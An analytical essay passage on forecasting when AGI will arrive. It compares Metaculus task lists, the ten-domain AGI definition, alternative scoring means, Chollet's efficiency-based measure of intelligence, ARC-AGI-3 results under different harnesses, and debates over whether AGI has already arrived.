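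A Winograd schema is a sentence whose pronoun only makes sense with some common knowledge, such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick thinks GPT-3 had already passed this task. That is generous, since GPT-4 scored slightly below 90% on Winogrande, a harder version, in 2023. But models have improved so much since then that this task is very unlikely to be what keeps them from passing the full test.

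OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. The early version of the Metaculus question also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which would probably disqualify any model trained on a large part of the internet, however good it was at mathematics. Metaculus appears to have dropped the limit.

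The Turing test is harder to judge. The Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, was last held in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tasks because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who is trying to expose the machine. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a human character. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Expert judges with more time might do better. Developers also usually train models to admit to being AI, so a model could fail this test even if it had the ability to pass.

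### The game that remains

By Mollick's tally, only the Atari game remained. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects keys and avoids traps, and can go a long time without scoring, which makes the game hard to learn by trial and error. Specialised programs had explored all the rooms by 2018, but with far more practice than the question's limit of a hundred hours. That limit is about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second, while researchers often train Atari programs on 200 million.

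General-purpose models have had a different problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o on seven Atari games without any training on them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model worked out that it needed to get the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. GPT-4o is an old model, so its result is weak evidence of what a system could do in late 2026.

The limit on practice measures an important ability, learning something new from limited experience. The choice of game is much more arbitrary. A company could probably train a model specifically for *Montezuma's Revenge* if it cared enough, and the question would then count as settled. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* similarly objects that someone could further train one language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The same network would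 then do all the tasks, but it might well be worse at everything unlike them.

The question requires a "unified" system, one that can, for instance, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it sees in the Atari game, so a bundle of separate programs would not qualify. One person betting on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave this requirement and the game as reasons to bet against it. The requirement also makes the question stricter in this respect than Davidson's definition of AGI, which a collection of narrow systems could satisfy.

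The distinction matters because developers often have several strong systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, came from an unreleased model. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, only helped to formalise and check the proof, so under a unified-system rule it gets no credit for finding it.

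The question's history fits the view that the last task to be completed determines when the question closes. AI had more or less managed three of the four tasks within about five years, but the question is still open after more than six. A forecaster who knew only how long the typical task would take would have expected the question to close earlier. When someone created the 2025 betting market, the Metaculus forecast was October 18, 2025. But at least part of the delay is due to which game the question uses and whether anyone wants to train a general system to play it.

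### Four harder tasks

A second Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", raises the standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, lists all four tasks:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using a robot body.
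- Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a large set of exam questions, known as MMLU.
- Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only the first attempt at each.

No robot appears to have built the model Ferrari from instructions, and the short Turing tests of 2025 were much easier than a two-hour one. These two tasks measure real abilities, although building the car matters only as an example of skilled work with unfamiliar parts. Since AGI doesn't require a robot, this question could stay open well after AGI arrives.

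The exam questions are a better example of an accident of wording. The best models have averaged around 90% since 2024, but *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. If the answer key is wrong often enough, a system that knows the right answers will miss the 75% minimum for that subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves the wording from February 2026, which drops the minimum and requires only the 90% average. Whatever the reason for the change, a low score in one subject no longer means failing the whole test.

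Another problem with APPS is that developers rarely publish scores on it now, so a model could pass without anyone checking. The rules partly allow for this by letting the question also resolve through a credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. Forecasting this question therefore partly means predicting what developers will claim and how those three people will vote.

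### How the forecasts moved

The community's median dates for the two questions have not always moved in the same direction.

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Latest figures | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, although models improved a great deal. Its date for general AI moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026. Better AI alone should not push back the date for the easier set of tasks. Forecasters probably saw strong models appear without anybody settling the Atari task and concluded that settling it would take longer.

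The latest forecasts are much earlier for both questions, with wide uncertainty. Metaculus puts the middle half of the probability for weakly general AI between September 2026 and November 2029, and for general AI between March 2028 and October 2036. Some of the probability for weakly general AI therefore lies in the past. That could be correct, because the question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the successful system, even if the judgment comes later.

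The harder tasks add about three years to the latest median, down from more than five and a half in October 2025. These gaps are useful because both forecasts come from the same website and have about the same number of forecasters, though not necessarily the same people. We can't tell from them how much of the delay comes from the robot and how much from the longer Turing test.

### Ten abilities and one score

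*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from research on human intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and many narrower ones, such as working out a rule from examples.

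Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this into ten domains and give each 10% of the total. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 with tasks similar to those psychologists give people. The next table shows their results converted into percentages of the marks available in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
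| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |
| **Minimum** | **0%** | **0%** |

The average score across domains more than doubled in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which makes AI look more than halfway to AGI. The lowest domain score stayed at zero because neither model could store new long-term memories. But the lowest score also doesn't reflect a great deal of progress, since GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one.

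A score of 100% means AGI, and there the two ways of scoring give the same result, because the average can reach 100% only if every domain does. They differ at any lower threshold. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory storage would score 90%. A threshold of 95% would require at least half marks for memory, even if every other domain were perfect. People who call 90% or 95% "close enough" are therefore choosing which weaknesses AGI may have.

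*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes the strict reading, that the definition requires parity across the whole profile, and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not qualify. It also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. As of August 2026, the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a poor guide to the best current models.

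### How much should one zero count?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths in some domains make up for a complete failure in another. He uses a family of averages that economists apply to partly substitutable inputs, and varies how heavily low scores count. The ordinary average is at one end of this range. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, gives low scores more weight, and the harmonic mean gives them even more.

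A single zero makes both of these stricter means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. The table applies his formula to the domain scores above. The last column raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%, as he suggests, and keeps its other scores the same.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 60% |
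| Geometric mean | 0% | 15% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The same improvement raises the average by three percentage points and the geometric mean by 39. Whether it looks like a minor or a major advance depends on whether one thinks weak abilities hold back the rest.

The 15% should not be taken literally, because it depends on the floor. A floor of 1% instead of one millionth would raise it to 39%. Fourati's own summary, which uses the 58% first reported for GPT-5, averages the results over a range of strictness and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He argues that these numbers are realistic partly because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. That now looks like weak support, because Metaculus forecasters expect the best score on those puzzles to reach about 96% before 2027, and models could improve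 at the puzzles without acquiring long-term memory.

Tests also don't need to combine everything into one number. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which AGI Society lists among the proposed frameworks, separates the breadth of a system's capabilities from how well it performs. That way, excellent performance on many tasks doesn't hide what the system can't do.

### The component without a trend

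For forecasting, how long each gap will take to close matters more than how many marks it is worth. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) consider how hard it will be to gain the marks GPT-5 missed. Khoja helped write the definition. They think ordinary research and engineering will probably close the gaps in vision, hearing, speed, working memory and retrieval, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough, perhaps only one as large as the first reasoning models.

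Memory storage accounts for 10 of the 43 percentage points that GPT-5 is missing. On a simple average, that is less than a quarter of the remaining distance to AGI, but if Khoja and Hiscott are right, the date AGI arrives could depend entirely on memory storage.

The other gaps are also easier to forecast than the memory gap. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. At that pace, models would reach the human average in less than another year. The memory score was zero in both 2023 and 2025, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. They have to rely on their judgment about research ideas or on how long similar breakthroughs took.

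Models can partly work around the problem by keeping a lot of text in view. Khoja and Hiscott argue that this is impractical over weeks or months, since the model starts each session in its original state. A human employee learns a company's habits over the first few months and doesn't need to reread every conversation each morning.

The gap appears not to have closed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems repeatedly play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*. By July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they learned from experience. The 100-hour limit in *Montezuma's Revenge* was meant to measure a similar ability, so two lists with different origins have a similar item remaining at the end.

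GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests, AGI Society reports. Learning within a game may therefore be much less of an obstacle than it was. Success at these games doesn't establish the separate ability to remember what happened last month and get better at a job because of it.

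Khoja gives a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. But a system with a perfect score might still fall short of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level cognitive abilities and that their score does not directly predict automation. Their definition leaves out specialised professional know-how and sets no limit on the system's running costs.

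The list could also omit a component. *A bad definition of AGI* says that language models lack something most humans have, which is easy to notice in the models' odd behaviour but hard to define. This is too vague to put a date on. Still, a list can delay a declaration of AGI only for the abilities it includes, so a system that masters every item may turn out to lack something nobody had tested.

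### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, have a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. It lists ten very different tasks, and AGI Society explains that the two men would treat success at eight, rather than all ten, as strong evidence of generality.

Requiring success on all ten tasks instead of at least eight can make a test much harder to pass. If each task independently had an 80% chance of success by the deadline, the chance of all ten succeeding would be 11%, but the chance of at least eight succeeding would be 68%. If the tasks all succeeded or failed together, both chances would be 80%. Allowing two failures matters most when the tasks are unrelated, or when one or two have awkward wording.

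Allowing AI to miss two of the ten tasks doesn't remove the problem of the slowest components. The date now depends on when AI completes its eighth task instead of its tenth, and the eighth is still very hard. Three of the tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. AI must do at least one of these three to pass.

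Very few people could do any of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks seem to require superintelligence rather than AGI. Marcus also helped produce the ten-domain definition, which sets the standard at a well-educated adult. An AI could meet that standard in every domain and Brundage could still lose the bet.

### Every task or every occupation

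The wording can make an even larger difference when a definition says "every". In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply did not reach 50% until 2116.

At first sight, the two dates contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The chance of automating all occupations by 2047 should therefore be at least as high as the chance of automating all tasks by then, which was 50%. Yet the forecast chance for occupations did not reach 50% until 69 years later.

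The answers are only partly inconsistent, because "task" can have a narrow meaning. A lawyer reads documents, drafts letters and questions witnesses, but also has to decide which of these a case needs and remember what the client said last year. If this coordination doesn't count as a task, machines could do every task and still be unable to do the job. That could explain some delay, but it seems unlikely to explain 69 years, because the same machines would already be better and cheaper than people at everything else, including research into how to coordinate tasks.

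The way AI Impacts asked the questions probably explains more of the gap. Different researchers answered the two questions, so few if any contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. Before answering, researchers who got the occupation question considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This makes the slowest job to automate easy to picture, while "every task" is easy to read as "tasks in general". Some may also have pictured jobs in which customers want a human, even though AI Impacts asked only whether automation would be feasible.

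A year earlier, the combined forecasts had been 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The task date moved 13 years closer over that year, which included the release of ChatGPT. In both surveys, the difference between the two wordings was much larger than 13 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute also used occupations in its survey of experts in April and May 2026. Its definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people who did extremely well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

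These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of them would agree it had arrived by then was 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% somewhat later. The 2050 date is 20 years after the latest Metaculus median for general AI. Wording alone can't explain the difference, since different people made the forecasts and the institute's definition leaves out Metaculus's robot requirement. But the institute's definition does require AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, which is far more than the Metaculus question requires.

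## Does success at bounded tasks tell us anything about general ability?

Beating the world chess champion, doing well on an exam and exploring every room of an Atari game are bounded tasks. People set the rules and defined success before any machine attempted them. If AGI is a different kind of thing, we can't use the years AI took to master such tasks to predict when AGI will arrive.

Some people who hold this view think machines mastered the earlier tasks through shortcuts that won't work for AGI. Others think that being good at a task is different from being able to learn new ones, or that AGI has no recognisable moment of success.

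### Chess without general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and joked that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The guess was reasonable because the only good chess players anyone knew were people, who can do much more than play chess. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, many people in the early days of computing assumed that a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess.

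Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could do nothing else. It won mainly by looking ahead through far more positions than a person could. The match showed that a machine can beat the world chess champion without general intelligence, which nobody could be sure of until someone had built one that did.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that people who saw successes like this as progress toward real intelligence were committing the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. They assumed that all work on AI lies on a single continuum with real intelligence at the end, so that any improvement brings the end closer. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his account. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the assumption to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

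Mitchell, a computer scientist, thinks people in AI still make this mistake. They hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps toward something much more general. She adds that modern systems can find unintended shortcuts. A neural network trained on questions about short texts may learn statistical patterns that give away the answers. It can then outscore people on a test called "reading comprehension" without being able to read as well as they do.

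Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because we know that trees have tops. Even a monkey that climbs faster every year will stop at the highest branch. Nobody knows whether current AI methods have a similar limit, so Dreyfus assumed what he needed to show. He was right, though, that improvement at one task doesn't measure how far away AGI is.

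It is also hard to tell from outside when progress on a task is blocked. In 2021, Mitchell gave self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as examples of technologies that had turned out much harder to build than people expected. Within about five years, two of the three had become ordinary products, in the form of driverless taxis and chatbots. Neither is AGI, so this doesn't refute her.

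### How shortcuts distort the record

If only some goals have shortcuts, researchers will tend to reach those first. In a made-up example, researchers set 100 goals, 60 of which have shortcuts. The time to reach each goal follows an exponential distribution, with a median of 30 years for goals with shortcuts and 300 years for the rest.

| | Goals | Reached in 70 years | Chance of reaching an unmet goal in the next ten years |
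|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut exists | 60 | 48 | 21% |
| No shortcut | 40 | 6 | 2.3% |

A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds of goal apart sees that the field has reached 54 of its 100 goals. If every goal had the same constant yearly chance of success, that record would imply about a 10% chance of reaching any unmet goal in the next ten years. That is more than four times too high for a goal with no shortcut. Looking only at the 46 unmet goals helps somewhat, since most of them have no shortcut, but their average ten-year chance is still 7%. Davidson's rule also partly guards against this overestimate, because it treats 70 years of failure as a sign that a goal is hard.

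The argument makes the record weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. I chose the 300-year median for goals without shortcuts in the example. A real forecaster would have to estimate it from the six such goals that the field had reached, and might not know which six they were. If the median were 80 years, the shortcuts would hardly matter.

People also choose which tasks to test. *AI is Racing Forward*, a 2024 essay, points out that we mostly judge AI on tasks that need little context and have clear right answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on. The essay imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold medals in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot seems close to mastering all sports, but it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate.

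The essay's real examples included planning a marketing campaign and working out why a team was doing badly. One reader replied that an AI could probably diagnose the team's problems if it had access to their emails and chat history. That is a good objection to some of the examples, because a system that lacks information may still have the ability, but it is a weaker objection to the general point. Until someone lets AI try a task, we don't know whether it lacks information or ability.

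### One system, many goals

Most examples of AI reaching a goal through a shortcut come from a period when each goal needed its own program. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess but could not answer questions on a law exam. Since large language models appeared, developers have trained one system and then found that it meets many goals.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. It also reports that the model beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. A system that meets 50 unrelated goals through shortcuts must have either a separate shortcut for each goal or one method that works for all of them, and such a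 method would be hard to distinguish from general ability.

A sceptic can answer that developers have been paying for the 50 shortcuts. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, takes roughly this position in a 2026 technical paper. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they already have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Developers can then train the models on chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. On this account, the models still depend on training for particular tasks, but they learn how to reason about each task instead of learning the answers.

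Human reasoning is also limited by what a person knows about a field, so the paper overstates the contrast when it claims otherwise. A good lawyer who knows nothing about engines will reason badly about why a car won't start. The important difference is that the lawyer could learn about engines fairly quickly, without a company first collecting a million solved examples.

Many successes in one system are better evidence of generality than the same successes spread over many systems. But the evidence still comes mainly from the kinds of task that developers trained for, which is also why the strong general factor in test scores doesn't settle the question. We need to see how the system does on tasks nobody prepared it for.

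### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system as good as they like at one game without making it any better at learning another. Chollet built his definition of intelligence around this problem.

We readily infer intelligence from skill because the inference works for people. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so anyone who plays well must have learned, and a person who can learn chess can usually learn other things. Deep Blue's engineers did the learning themselves and built the results into the machine. Chollet uses this difference to answer a common complaint in AI, that once a machine can do a task, critics decide the task never required thinking. He believes the complaint confuses the intelligence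 of the people who wrote the program with the program they produced.

He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. His full formula is long, but the credit a system earns for each task is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is a weighted average of these credits over the whole range. Prior knowledge and experience are amounts of information relevant to the task. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of the shortest good solution that remains to be found by someone who already has the shortest program that handles the training examples. If later situations all resemble the examples, the difficulty is 0, and even perfect skill earns no credit.

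Suppose two systems learn to play an unfamiliar game equally well, and the game's generalisation difficulty is the same for both. The first needed 10 units of knowledge and experience, and the second needed 1,000. Under Chollet's formula, the first system's score for the game is 100 times higher, even though the two are equally skilled.

So success at a single task doesn't prove intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new tasks. The 47 years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue's win then measure how long people took to build one skill into a machine, and are weak evidence of how long they will take to build a machine that can learn skills for itself.

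*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it. Defining intelligence as efficient learning also creates a more practical problem for predicting when AGI will arrive, because it doesn't matter for that purpose how AGI acquires its abilities. If human work consisted of a fixed list of tasks, developers could build the skills one at a time. Davidson's collection of several thousand narrow systems would then be AGI, even if none of them could learn anything new.

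Chollet's definition therefore matters more if work keeps producing tasks that nobody prepared for. It clearly produces some, such as applying a new law or helping a customer with an odd problem. Nobody has measured how many, or how often the skills developers have already built into AI systems would be good enough to handle them.

### Learning games without instructions

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Simply making language models larger hardly helped, and the test remained unsolved for about five years, until developers trained models to reason at length before answering.

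Even this test has shortcuts. Developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The test's designers believe this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, they report that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in its reasoning, although their instructions mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small model with 75 million parameters, trained only on these puzzles. The company says the model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on one chip. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version.

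On March 25, 2026, ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the earlier puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can use at most a few keys and a click, and gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects so that general knowledge would be of little use. They published only 25 games and deliberately made the others different. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means some people solved each one, so a typical person might still fail many.

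The scoring follows Chollet's idea of efficiency. For each level, the designers divide the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that finds the answer by trying everything will therefore score close to zero. Later levels count for more in the overall score.

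| Model | Tested in 2026 | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider's context management | 99.9% |

For a while the test looked extremely hard. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two models released after the test's launch. Less than six months after the launch, Astra had almost finished the games.

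### Two scores for one model

The last two rows of the table describe the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees and remembers between moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI explained in July that this handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol because the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

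Astra gained even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with OpenAI's context management, the model scored 96.7% even with no extended reasoning, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. In the standard harness, it did better with no extended reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but the model may have put more of its thinking into the notes it was allowed to keep.

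OpenAI reached 99.9% with settings that contain no knowledge of the games and that any customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts settings like these as fair, as long as testers state the settings and the cost. Researchers have also improved scores on these games with software written specifically for them. In one early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used such software, but stayed at 0% on another game. Treating that improvement as progress toward general ability would be a small example of Dreyfus's fallacy, since it had almost nothing to do with learning new games.

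The right score for comparing Astra with earlier models is 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. But the 99.9% is a better answer to whether an AI system can learn these games at all, because the people who set the human baseline also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

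The 62.7% is also better than it looks. Because of the squaring, a system would get that score if it finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games, which are easier. With its context management on, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could solve the games.

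So a system can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience, which Chollet said no record of success at bounded tasks could demonstrate. This is strong evidence against the view that AI had made no progress on this ability. It is much less clear how general the ability is. Chollet asked for learning across a broad range of tasks, and small puzzle games on a grid cover a narrow range. ARC Prize itself describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. Outsiders also can't check how many similar games Astra practised on before the test, and earlier systems solved the previous puzzles through that kind of practice.

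TNW reports that at launch Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. The index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines many tests. A few days later, Astra tied for first place on a rebuilt version with harder tasks. The comparison therefore depends on which tests are used, but an eightfold improvement at learning games clearly did not bring an eightfold improvement at everything else.

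AGI must also be no more expensive than a person. Astra cost $18,817 to run on the 55 games behind the 99.9%, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved, so Astra cost at least 19 times as much per game.

Tests like these could serve as a separate reference class. They come closer to measuring general learning than chess does, and AI systems have beaten them within five years. But designers aim each test just beyond what current systems can do, and write a new one when systems beat it. We should therefore expect systems to beat each test quickly, however far away AGI is.

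### Has AGI already arrived?

People disagreed about whether Astra's results showed that it was AGI. According to TNW, OpenAI declared that the AGI era had begun, but Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". His colleague Greg Kamradt said only that Astra had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark", in a comment that OpenAI published with the launch.

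In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), written when people were asking whether OpenAI's o3 was AGI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a momentous milestone should be obvious once someone has reached it. The first atom bomb test, for example, left no doubt that the bomb worked. They expect nothing comparable for AGI. In their view, an announcement that AGI exists would not give governments or companies anything definite to do, because the economic effects would depend on how people used the technology over the following decades.

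If they are right, asking when AGI will arrive is a bit like asking when a child becomes tall, because there is no exact date. Plenty of past goals have the same problem. Davidson's list of technologies includes electrification and solar power, and no clear event marked the dates he chose as their end points. So the lack of an exact date doesn't show that AGI belongs in a class by itself.

In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They count a system as generally intelligent if it has enough breadth and depth of ability. They don't require it to be perfect, to do everything or to think like a person. They point out that no human is perfect or can do everything either, and that we credit other people with intelligence on the kind of evidence that language models now provide.

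By that definition, AGI arrived about 70 years after the Dartmouth proposal. This is close to the 75-year median on Davidson's list, so the reference class would have given a very good forecast. But the definition leaves out cost and allows large gaps in ability. A system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most people's jobs for a month without help. Someone who wants to know when AI can do virtually all cognitive work would need a separate forecast.

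### Are people generally intelligent?

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist, even in people. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised for the physical world and for dealing with other people. He says we are bad at chess compared with machines, and that we feel general only because we can't imagine the problems we can't think about.

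Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but Hassabis argued that the human brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, let alone aircraft.

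LeCun answered that this was partly a dispute about words, and that being able to learn something in principle is of little use if learning it would take an impossible amount of time or memory. He used the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, to illustrate how specialised brains are. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible signals, and the number of ways to sort those signals into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to that number. LeCun estimated that a few quadrillion bits are enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so a brain can carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible sortings.

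The calculation is sound, but it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. Almost all of those sortings are random lists that nobody would want to learn. AGI has to match people, and people don't need universal intelligence to do their jobs. The disagreement matters more for what it suggests about the structure of human ability. If LeCun is right that it is a bundle of specialised skills, AI may have to acquire them separately, and the date of AGI would depend on the skill that takes longest. If people instead get most of their abilities from one general way of learning, a single advance could supply many of the abilities AI still lacks.

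### When is a system open-ended?

Some people who think AGI has no analogue use the term "open-ended" to distinguish it from narrow AI milestones. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, and after Astra's success it named open-ended innovation as something it might test next. The term needs a definition before anyone can say when AI will be capable of open-ended innovation.

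Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They consider a system that produces a series of things, such as designs or proofs, and an observer who tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable.

Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The series is novel if, however much the observer has seen, the items keep getting harder to predict. For any *t* and any later item *T*, there must be a still later item *T*′ with

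*L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*)

The series is learnable if seeing more of it always helps. For any item *T*, and any *t*′ between *t* and *T*,

*L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*)

A screen of random static fails because watching it longer never makes the next frame easier to predict. A machine that repeats a thousand designs in a fixed order also fails, because an observer who has seen them all has nothing left to learn.

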